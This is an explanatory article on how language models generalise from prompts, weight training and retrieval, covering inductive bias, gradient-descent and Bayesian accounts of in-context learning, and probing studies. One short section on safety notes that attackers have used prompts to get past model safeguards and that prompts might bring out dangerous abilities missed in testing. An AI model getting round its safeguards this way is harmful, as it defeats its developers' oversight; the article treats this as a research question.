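# How large language models generalise from context, from weight training and from retrieval

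## What are the ways a language model can learn, and what is an inductive bias?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, then a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers make a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the network predicts a huge collection of documents well, but it can keep learning afterwards. A user can show it a new task by putting a few examples in a prompt. A developer can train it further on chosen texts or by rewarding some of its answers. An application can search a library of documents and paste whatever looks relevant into the prompt.

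Suppose a shop wants its assistant to know that customers have 30 days to return goods. Any of these methods can get the assistant to repeat the rule. The shop also cares whether the assistant will refuse a return on day 31, and whether it will start applying the 30 days to repairs, which the rule never mentioned. Generalisation is what a learner does with cases that its data did not cover, and in language models it can depend on how the model received the information.

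### How a model turns text into a prediction

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The adjustable numbers in the network are called weights or parameters. The context window is the text the model can use for its next prediction, including the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. In 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 has a context window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

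The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. Attention lets one position use information from others. For the current token, a layer computes a score for each token so far, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the tokens' lists in those proportions. In "Anna put the keys in the drawer because she", a large share for "Anna" would help the model link "she" to Anna. The lists are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for each prompt. The weights determine how it computes the scores and mixtures, and they stay the same for every prompt, so changing the prompt can greatly change the network's behaviour without changing its weights.

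Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through one prediction with a toy vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the network gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Training compares such probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token: about 0.42 if the document continued with "cat", and 2.3 if it continued with "car". Added up over a text, this is the next-token loss:

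$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss fastest. Training changes the weights in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and repeats this a very large number of times.

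### The four routes

**In-context learning** means adapting to examples or information in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. For example, if a prompt contains three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, a capable model will supply the French. Krishnamurthy writes the prediction as $p(y \mid P, x; \theta)$, where $P$ holds the examples, $x$ is the new query, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the weights. If the examples in $P$ were film reviews marked good or bad, the same $\theta$ would sort reviews instead, without anyone scoring the model's answers. Learning from a handful of worked examples is the traditional case, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also includes broader abilities, such as picking up an unfamiliar language without any worked examples.

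**Gradient training on text** stores what the model learns in its weights, so it is a form of in-weights learning. Self-supervised training, which developers use for pretraining, needs no separate labels because the model learns to predict each token of raw text from the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on chosen texts or example answers. For example, the shop might write several hundred conversations in which an assistant applies the 30-day rule correctly, then train the model on them. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

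**Reinforcement learning** also changes the weights, but the model produces its own training text. The model samples a complete output, known as a rollout, and the output receives a score, called the reward. The update then makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. The reward may come from a second model that developers trained on human rankings, or from a program that checks the answer. Krishnamurthy's example of the second kind is nanochat, a small open-source system by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. It samples several answers to each maths problem, extracts the final number from each, and awards 1 if the number is right and 0 if it is wrong. This provides less information than a document, which has a correct token at every position, because one number scores the whole answer, including steps that had no effect on whether it was right.

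**Retrieval** means finding stored items relevant to a query and using them in the prediction. When a customer asks about returns, software looks up the returns page in the shop's policy database and adds it to the prompt next to the question.

| Route | What changes | Where the information sits | How long it lasts | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Activations only | The context window | Until the text leaves the window | The content of the prompt |
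| Self-supervised or supervised training | The weights | Spread through the weights | Until later training disturbs it | Next-token loss on given text |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Spread through the weights | Until later training disturbs it | Reward on the model's own rollouts |
| Retrieval | The store, then the prompt | An external store, then the context window | In the store, until someone edits or deletes it | A search for relevant items |

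In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so everything the model picked up is gone by the next call unless someone puts it back into the prompt, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Products that seem to remember their users often work by putting this information back. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes a user who states a preference on Tuesday. Claude writes a note, and on Thursday the software inserts it at the top of a new conversation, without any change to the weights.

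Information in the weights survives from one conversation to the next, but further training can damage it. Severe damage is usually called catastrophic forgetting. In Krishnamurthy's geometric explanation, the gradient for a new body of text generally points partly along directions that mattered for the old one, so a step that improves the new predictions also disturbs the old ones. Deliberately removing information is awkward for much the same reason. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates external stores strongest for tracing and deleting information, and memory inside the model weakest. If the shop cuts its returns period to 14 days, it can edit one page in a database, but an assistant that learned the old rule in fine-tuning needs another round of training, which may have side effects.

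The boundaries between the routes are somewhat blurred. *Learning to Remember* classes temporary caches of activations as "parametric" memory along with the weights, whereas the table separates the routes by whether the weights change. Retrieval is harder to classify. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) says it has a "dual identity" because a document starts in an external store, but once it enters the prompt, the model handles it like any other context. If the shop's assistant gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the returns page or the model may have misread it.

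In-context learning also exists because of gradient training. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises the two loops described in the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. In the outer loop, gradient updates shape the weights over a broad range of tasks. In the inner loop, the finished model adapts to the examples in its context, using habits it acquired during the outer loop.

### Inductive bias

Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 will answer 16, because each number is double the last. But "add 2, then add 4, then add 6" also begins 2, 4, 8, and its next term is 14. This second rule arises naturally in geometry, where it gives the largest number of regions into which $n$ circles can divide a plane, $n^2 - n + 2$ (MathWorld, *Plane Division by Circles*). Infinitely many other rules also fit. Adding $c(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$ to the formula leaves the first three terms unchanged, because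 the extra part is zero for each of them, but the fourth becomes $14 + 6c$, which can be any number if $c$ is chosen to suit.

So the data rule out many rules but leave more than one possible. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than agreement with the examples.

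In Bayesian terms, much of this preference comes from the prior, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it has any data. Suppose a learner starts out thinking that doubling is nine times as likely as the adding rule. Both rules predict 2, 4, 8 with certainty, so seeing those numbers leaves the ratio at nine to one, and the learner answers 16 because of its prior.

A learner needs bias in this sense, because without preferences it would have no grounds for any prediction beyond its examples. Gordon and desJardins also cite the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats another on average across all possible problems. A learner does well because its preferences suit the problems it meets, and the same preferences will make it do worse on others.

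Their second example shows how such a preference can stay hidden. A learner must work out which blocks will stay put on a table. It is given a small blue cube, which stays put, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that favours colour concludes that blue blocks are stable, while one that favours shape concludes that cubes are. Both conclusions fit these two blocks, and only a block that combines the colour of one with the shape of the other, such as a small blue sphere, can show which conclusion is right.

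Suppose there are a thousand training blocks instead of two, and every cube is blue and every sphere is red. Testing the learner on more blue cubes and red spheres measures in-distribution generalisation, which is performance on new cases from the same source as the training cases. The colour rule and the shape rule both get a perfect score on this test, so it can't show which rule the learner has picked up, however many blocks it includes. A test on blue spheres measures out-of-distribution generalisation, which is performance on cases that differ systematically from the training cases. The colour rule gets every blue sphere wrong.

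With real text, it is often unclear whether a test is in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Nobody can say exactly what distribution a set of news articles came from, and the test questions may have appeared in the pretraining data. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial languages, each with a grammar that assigns a probability to every string of symbols. They therefore know that new strings from the training grammar are in-distribution and strings from a different language are out-of-distribution.

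A learner's bias also differs from its algorithm, the procedure that takes it from examples to a prediction. For example, a program might go down a list of rules and return the first one that fits. If doubling is at the top of the list, the program continues 2, 4, 8 with 16. If the adding rule (add 2, then 4, then 6) is at the top, it answers 14, although the procedure is the same. Gordon and desJardins would call the contents of the list a representational bias and the order of the search a procedural one.

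Nobody writes down a language model's preferences among rules. When a developer fine-tunes the model, these preferences come from the network's design, the training method and the starting weights. When the same model learns from a prompt, they come from how it learned to use prompts during pretraining. There is no obvious reason for the two sets of preferences to favour the same rule for a given set of examples. Retrieval adds the search method's preference for some documents over others, which determines what the model has to work with.

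### Why the comparison matters for safety

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) first raised the comparison as a safety question in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. The paper lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, and the first challenge is that in-context learning is a black box. Researchers could observe it working, but they disagreed about whether it was a form of pattern-matching or a learning algorithm running inside the network.

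In-context learning is a safety concern mostly because developers train and test a model before release, while prompts come afterwards. A prompt can steer a model towards the behaviour its developer wants, but attackers have also used prompts to get past safeguards. Anwar and colleagues argue that without understanding how in-context learning works, it is hard to predict how a prompt will change a model's behaviour in use, or whether it might bring out a dangerous ability that testing missed.

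Anwar and colleagues also discuss a mathematical result that suggests a possible limit on safeguards. A fairly small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate any continuous function if given the right prompt. If deployed models had this property, no amount of safety fine-tuning could rule out every unwanted behaviour. However, the proof uses hand-built weights and impractically long prompts, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a model. The result is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it is far from showing that safeguards must fail.

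One research question is how in-context learning resembles and differs from existing ways of learning. Earlier work mostly treated it as supervised learning from a few labelled examples, but models also learn from the explanations, corrections and samples of reasoning in real prompts. The answer to this question affects how far a developer can trust a test. Suppose a shop fine-tunes its assistant on the returns rule and checks how it handles exchanges and late parcels. The results carry over to an assistant that reads the rule in its prompt only if fine-tuning and in-context learning generalise in the same way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information by each method and found that the two often generalise differently, with in-context learning usually the more flexible.

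## Which learning algorithm does a model run in context?

In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the learning must take place in the activations as the network computes its next token. Researchers have proposed that the network may fit a small model to the examples by gradient descent, or update the probabilities of different hypotheses by Bayes' rule. They have also proposed simpler mechanisms, such as recognising a task from training or copying an earlier part of the prompt.

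Three claims about each of these procedures need to be checked separately. The first is that there are weights with which a transformer would run the procedure. The second is that training a small transformer on an artificial task produces such weights. The third is that a language model trained on ordinary text also runs the procedure. A proof of the first claim is little evidence for the third, because training on ordinary text may not produce those weights.

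### Gradient descent

Most of this research uses linear regression, because its mathematics is well understood. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes the standard set-up. Each input $x_i$ is a list of 20 random numbers, and its label $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by a coefficient. The prompt gives several inputs with their labels, followed by a query, $x_{\text{query}}$, whose label the transformer has to predict. The coefficients $w$ are new in every prompt, so the transformer can't memorise them during training and has to work from the examples.

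One way to estimate $w$ is gradient descent on the squared errors:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w = 0$ every prediction is zero, so the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step against the gradient, with step size $\eta$, gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is then

$$\hat{y} = w_1 \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

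This is a weighted sum of the labels, in which a label counts for more if its input points in a similar direction to the query. Attention also computes a weighted sum. Each earlier token has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, the current token has a query vector $q$, and the score for token $i$ is $k_i \cdot q$. Linear attention skips the usual conversion of scores into shares and outputs $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q)$. If the keys are $x_i$, the values are $y_i$ and the query vector is $x_{\text{query}}$, this output is the gradient descent prediction without the factor $\eta$, which the layer's weights can supply.

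This construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found a more elaborate one for standard transformers, and another for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Both groups then checked what training produces. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the hand-built ones. The layer and the gradient step also lost the same amount of accuracy on inputs larger than those in training.

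One gradient step is a crude method, though. Suppose a prompt has two examples, the input (1, 0) with label 2 and the input (1, 1) with label 5. The only coefficients that fit both are (2, 3), so the query (1, 0) should get 2 and the query (0, 1) should get 3. One gradient step from zero predicts $7\eta$ for the first query and $5\eta$ for the second. No step size can make both right, because the larger prediction goes to the query with the smaller answer. Both inputs have a 1 in first place, so the step adds both labels into the first coefficient. Preconditioned gradient descent corrects for this overlap by multiplying the step by a matrix. Here the ideal matrix is the inverse of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which turns the step's (7, 5) into (2, 3).

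A single linear attention layer can store one fixed matrix that suits typical inputs, but it can't compute a new inverse for each prompt. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that the optimal weights for such a layer store this kind of matrix when the inputs are normally distributed. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, there are no typical correlations to correct, and the method reduces to plain gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved a similar result for plain gradient descent.

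With more layers, trained transformers no longer match plain gradient descent. The five-layer models that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than five plain steps, and closely resembled a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found a better match in Newton's method, which computes an inverse for each prompt. An iterative version starts with a rough guess at the inverse and improves it by repeated multiplication. Once the guess is reasonably close, each round roughly squares the error, so that 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001, whereas each step of gradient descent only shrinks the error by a constant factor. Successive layers of the trained transformers matched successive rounds of Newton's method, with each middle layer covering about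 three rounds. The transformers also handled strongly overlapping inputs, which greatly slow gradient descent. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run Newton's method at about one round per layer, so the trained networks must use a more efficient method than the construction in the proof.

In the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, depth also affected which textbook method a model most resembled. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, although the match was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors exactly. Each input had eight numbers, so with fewer than eight examples many sets of coefficients fit the prompt perfectly. The deep models behaved as if they used the set with the smallest coefficients overall, as the usual form of least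 squares does. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this tendency came from the training data, where the coefficients clustered around zero.

Matching outputs don't show how the network computes them. Akyürek and colleagues therefore used probes, small separate models trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. A probe could recover $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the fitted coefficients from around layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

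### Bayesian inference

Akyürek and colleagues also added noise to the labels. The trained transformers then matched ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the coefficients across prompts. The penalty is larger when the labels are noisier, because each example then gives less information about the coefficients. For data of this kind, ridge regression with this penalty gives the Bayesian prediction.

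A Bayesian predictor takes every hypothesis $h$ about where the data came from and weights its prediction by how probable the hypothesis is, given the examples $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid D), \qquad p(h \mid D) \propto p(D \mid h)\, p(h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the prior. The sum becomes an integral if the hypotheses form a continuous range. This formula is the posterior predictive.

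Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compared transformers with exact Bayesian predictors on coin flips, among other sequences. They trained one small transformer on coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the Bayesian prediction for another head is 80% under the first prior and about 92% under the second. They then gave both transformers the same flips from 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the transformer trained on such coins had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the exact Bayesian predictors.

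Next-token training pushes a network towards this result. If the sequences come from the prior, no predictor has a lower expected loss than the Bayesian one, so a large enough network should approach it with enough training, whatever calculation it uses inside. Errors on unfamiliar data are therefore more informative. In another experiment, Feder and Urbanke used 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. After training, they scrambled the symbols so that the old pairing no longer applied. A Bayesian predictor that keeps the old assumption goes on making avoidable errors however long the sequence gets. After 1,024 symbols in one version of the test, its loss was 2.299 bits per symbol above that of a predictor that knew the true source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits above. Far fewer methods would make an error of that size than would give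 the right answers after enough data.

Small networks can still fall well short of the optimum. When the pairing was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer models did no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training came close to the optimum.

These transformers were trained only on artificial data. For language models, the best-known Bayesian account is by Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma (2021). *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) summarises it as the view that pretraining teaches the model a range of hidden concepts, or tasks, and the examples in a prompt point it to the appropriate one. For example, a few film reviews marked good or bad would raise the probability that the task is classifying reviews and lower the probability of most other tasks.

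It is difficult to test directly whether a language model is a Bayesian learner, because nobody knows its prior. However, a Bayesian learner must satisfy one condition whatever its prior is, provided that the order of the data carries no information. Take the coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After one head, the Bayesian prediction for another is 68%. A second head would raise it to about 76.5%, and a tail would lower it to 50%. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each flip, is 0.68 × 76.5% + 0.32 × 50% = 68%, the same as the prediction before the flip. Each flip can change a Bayesian learner's prediction, but the expected change is zero, which is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test language models and found violations, which is evidence against exact Bayesian inference, though not against a rough approximation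 to it.

The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts may also describe the same computation. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied sequences in which each symbol depends on one of the last few symbols. The rule linking the two symbols is the same in every sequence, so a transformer can store it in its weights. How often each earlier position matters varies between sequences, so the transformer has to infer that from context. The exact Bayesian answer has no simple formula, but D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent for quantities that must add up to one, gives a first-order approximation to it.

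They also showed how three layers can carry out this step. The first estimates which earlier position was responsible for each symbol, the second adds up the estimates across the sequence, and the third converts the totals into shares and uses them to predict the next symbol. Transformers they trained from scratch had similar attention patterns and made similar predictions. In this case, the network approximates Bayesian inference by taking a gradient step.

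### Recognition and copying

If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and a model correctly translates a fourth, the translation must already have been in its weights, because the examples don't contain enough information to work it out. They only helped the model recognise the task. In the regression experiments, by contrast, the coefficients are new each time, so the model has to learn them from the prompt. Real prompts can require both recognition and new learning, and how much a model relies on each depends partly on how diverse the tasks in its training data were.

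Copying is simpler still. A layer usually contains several attention computations side by side, called heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) identified a type called induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied how these contribute to in-context learning. Suppose "Anna Kowalska" appears early in a prompt and the latest word is "Anna". An induction head raises the probability that "Kowalska" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position information about the previous token, so the position of "Kowalska" includes the information that "Anna" came just before. The induction head searches for a position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token there. The same two steps work for a string of random symbols, so the model does not need to have seen the text in training.

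Copying may also be a first step in more complicated learning. The gradient descent construction needs each input and its label in the same token, but prompts normally put them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on the separated format. Just before its loss dropped, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, apparently because it had begun to merge each input with its label. The finished model performed as well as one gradient step rather than two, which is consistent with the first layer copying and the second learning. This worked only when the first layer used ordinary rather than linear attention.

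Function vectors are evidence for recognition. Todd and colleagues (2023) gave language models prompts with examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over many such prompts. They then added the resulting vector to the activations for a prompt that contained no examples, and the model often performed the task anyway. So for at least some tasks, the examples produce a compact signal that identifies the task, and the model uses knowledge in its weights to perform it. Function vectors don't explain how the model derives that signal from the examples.

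### Do the regression results apply to language models?

Shen and colleagues argued that researchers had been too quick to apply conclusions from regression experiments to language models. Training a model only on lists of inputs and labels optimises it for in-context learning on one family of tasks. Language models train on ordinary text, where such lists are rare, and develop in-context learning as a by-product.

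They also found the hand-built weights implausible. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues, scaled up to LLaMA-7B (a language model with seven billion parameters), would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This evidence is limited because the construction only fixes certain products of matrices, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that many different weights would give the same products.

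A better argument against gradient descent is that the order of the examples affects the model's predictions. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, and its predictions changed with the order. Versions of gradient descent that take one example at a time also depend on order, but when the model was fine-tuned with them, reordering the examples changed its predictions much less. Sensitivity to order is also a problem for simple Bayesian accounts that treat the examples as an unordered set. A Bayesian account of ordinary text could allow for it, since order usually matters in text.

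Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples, using four text classification datasets. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared. Switching from in-context learning to fine-tuning changed the results more than reordering the in-context examples did. In-context learning was also usually more accurate. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompt may let the model recognise a task it has already learned, whereas fine-tuning on so few examples overfits.

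These results are good evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model. They are a weaker test of the proposal by von Oswald and colleagues that the network fits a much smaller model inside its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, but they had to guess which matrix to use because an exhaustive search was not feasible. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

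### Pretrained models on hidden Markov sequences

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) examines all three claims for a single kind of data, generated by hidden Markov models. An example is a machine that is either healthy or faulty and shows a green or red light. Its state changes at random from time to time, and each state has its own probability of showing red. Someone who sees only the lights has to infer the state. One red light may be weak evidence of a fault, but a long run of them suggests one.

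The study used sequences with four hidden states and two, four or eight visible symbols. For each number of symbols, Dai and colleagues tested every combination of five levels of how predictable the state changes were and five levels of how reliably the symbols revealed the state, for a total of 75 configurations. They generated 4,096 sequences per configuration and measured predictions after contexts of 4 to 4,096 symbols. The 12 pretrained models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. None were fine-tuned for the task.

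As the context grew, the predictions generally approached those of an optimal predictor that knew the true probabilities. The Qwen models did this most consistently. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse at 4,096 symbols, and the OLMo models got worse from about 1,024. In the easiest configuration, where the same symbol repeats forever, most models did not keep predicting that symbol, probably because of their pretraining on ordinary text. Dai and colleagues left this case out of their later analysis.

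They compared the models with several known methods:

| Method | How it predicts the next symbol | Comparison with the language models |
|---|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | Estimates the hidden Markov model's probabilities in repeated passes over the sequence | Ruled out: far better after very short contexts |
| Linear n-gram | Adds up a separate contribution from each of the last few symbols | Close in some configurations |
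| Non-linear n-gram | Treats each combination of the last few symbols as a separate case | Close in some configurations |
| Spectral | Builds an update rule from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples | Close in some configurations |

No method matched the language models in every configuration and at every length. Dai and colleagues proved that a transformer can run each of the last three, so the proof could not show which one the models use. They also trained a small transformer on sequences from one fixed hidden Markov model and found that a single layer was enough. It attended mostly to the last few symbols, and its output weights were almost the same as those of the best linear n-gram predictor. However, this network could store the probabilities in its weights during training, while a pretrained model has to learn them from the prompt.

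To find out what pretrained models do, Dai and colleagues probed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. Each candidate method computes intermediate quantities as it processes a sequence. The optimal predictor, for example, tracks the probability of each hidden state. The probe reduces the activations at one layer to the few directions in which they vary most, then uses ridge regression to predict one of these quantities from the result. If the predictions are accurate on new sequences, the quantity is decodable at that layer.

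They then tested whether the model uses the quantity. For pairs of sequences that implied different hidden states, they ran the model on one sequence and replaced some of its activations with information from the other. If later layers use that information, the prediction should move towards the one appropriate to the second sequence. The broadest intervention swapped all the activations at one position in one layer. A narrower one swapped only the directions used by the probe, and the narrowest made the smallest change that would bring the probe's reading to the desired value.

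In several cases, the probe could decode information that had little or no effect on the prediction when changed. When states changed slowly and symbols were unreliable, the probe could decode the state probabilities from the first three layers, yet even swapping all the activations in those layers did not redirect the prediction. The probe could also recover the prediction of a bigram model, which considers only the latest symbol. Changing that information had a strong effect when the latest symbol nearly identified the state, but almost none when the prediction required a longer history. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, the state probabilities were decodable but no intervention worked.

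These results are compatible. A successful probe shows that some weighted sum of the activations tracks a quantity, but later layers may never compute that sum. Attention offers another explanation for the early-layer results. An intervention at one position leaves earlier positions unchanged, so later layers can still collect the original evidence from them.

N-gram prediction had the strongest effect of the candidate methods across both types of sequence. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations based on a limited window of recent symbols rather than optimal inference over the whole sequence. Such approximations can still give near-optimal predictions, because old symbols often carry little information about the current state. But the quantity they used for the n-gram method was essentially its prediction for the next symbol, and the late layers of a language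 model already hold something close to the model's own prediction. Changing one may therefore change the other even if the model used a different method. The interventions are better evidence of which information affects the output than of which algorithm produced it.

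## Why does knowing the algorithm not reveal how it will generalise?

Even if researchers proved that a language model learns from its prompt by gradient descent, they couldn't say how it would answer a question that the prompt's examples leave open. A regression problem with only one example shows why.

### One example, different answers

The prompt contains the input $x = (1, 1)$ with the label 2, and the learner predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Any coefficients that add to 2 fit this example, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). For the query (1, 0), the learner predicts $w_1$.

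Plain gradient descent starts with both coefficients at zero. The gradient of the squared error is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)(1, 1)$, so every step adds the same amount to both. Gradient descent therefore converges to (1, 1) and predicts 1.

Now suppose the learner uses the diagonal preconditioner $P$ = diag(9, 1). The first coefficient moves nine times as far as the second, so the learner ends at (1.8, 0.2) and predicts 1.8.

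The starting point matters too. Plain gradient descent from (3, 0) subtracts the same amount from both coefficients and stops at (2.5, −0.5), the perfect fit closest to where it began. This is the general rule for linear regression, according to Vardi's (2022) survey of the mathematical results, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

| Gradient descent | Final coefficients | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
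|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, from zero | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| With $P$ = diag(9, 1), from zero | (1.8, 0.2) | 2 | 1.8 |
| Plain, from (3, 0) | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |

The preconditioner does the same job as a prior. Take a Bayesian learner who expects both coefficients to be somewhere around zero, with a variance of 9 for the first and 1 for the second. If the prior is normal and the labels have no noise, the learner's average estimate after seeing the example is

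$$\hat{w} = \frac{Px}{x^\top P x}\, y = \frac{(9, 1)}{10} \times 2 = (1.8,\ 0.2)$$

where $P$ is now the covariance matrix of the prior. This learner expects the first coefficient to be larger, so it gives that coefficient most of the credit for the label. Equal variances would give (1, 1), and a prior centred on (3, 0) with equal variances would give (2.5, −0.5).

In a transformer, pretraining sets the preconditioner. Suppose the first input is a length, and the pretraining data is converted from feet to yards. Every recorded length is now a third as large, so its coefficient has to be three times as large to produce the same labels, and the variance of that coefficient across prompts is nine times as large. For this kind of rescaling in linear transformers with several layers, Ahn and colleagues proved that training has a critical point (weights where the gradient is zero, so training could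 settle there) at which each layer takes a preconditioned step. The preconditioner is proportional to the inverse of the inputs' covariance. If the two inputs varied equally when the length was in feet, this is diag(9, 1) in yards, which is also the covariance of the coefficients. So a model pretrained on yards would lean towards 1.8, and one pretrained on feet would lean towards 1, even on the same prompt.

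### Features, noise and depth

A language model would run any such procedure on its activations, which pretraining also shapes. For the blocks on a table, the first number could stand for blue and the second for cube. The example (1, 1) is then a blue cube with a stability score of 2. The query (1, 0) is a blue sphere, and plain gradient descent gives it a score of 1.

Now suppose the network represents colour three times as strongly as shape. The blue cube becomes (3, 1) and the blue sphere becomes (3, 0). Plain gradient descent from zero ends at (0.6, 0.2) and gives the sphere a score of 1.8, the same score that diag(9, 1) produced, but without a preconditioner. Someone who had correctly identified the algorithm as plain gradient descent could still mispredict the sphere's score, because the preference for colour is in the features.

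A model may also use different algorithms for different prompts. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer can choose between algorithms in two ways. It can compute a simple statistic from the examples in the prompt and use it to decide between, say, regression and classification. Or it can run several algorithms on some of the examples, test them on the rest and keep the best.

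They also trained a transformer on regression problems with two levels of label noise, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. Ridge regression is the best method for both levels, but each needs a different penalty. After 20 examples, the transformer came close to the best possible error at both levels, which no single penalty can achieve. Transformers trained on only one noise level did worse on the other. If the coefficients have a variance of 1, the right penalties are 0.01 and 0.25. Fitted to our single example, ridge regression with these penalties gives different predictions for the query (1, 0), about 0.995 and 0.89. The experiment doesn't show how the transformer would handle a noise level of 2, which it never saw in training.

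Depth also matters because a network with a fixed number of layers can't run gradient descent until it converges. In the construction by Bai and colleagues, $L + 1$ layers approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent, with an error that accumulates in proportion to $L$. Stopping early also favours some solutions over others. For example, only the coefficients (1, 1) fit both the input (1, 0) with label 1 and the input (0, 0.1) with label 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, each step halves the error in the first coefficient but removes only half a percent of the error in the second, because the second input's values are small. After ten steps, the coefficients are about 0.999 and 0.05.

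### Almost any learner can count as Bayesian

Knowing that a model is Bayesian reveals very little about how it will generalise unless the prior is also known. In the one-example problem, a prior centred on (5, −3) gives an answer of 5, and choosing a different prior can give any other number.

Bayesian inference can reproduce any language model's predictions, however strange they are. The model's next-token probabilities multiply together to give a probability for every possible text. If that distribution is the only hypothesis, with a prior probability of one, Bayes' rule returns the model's own predictions.

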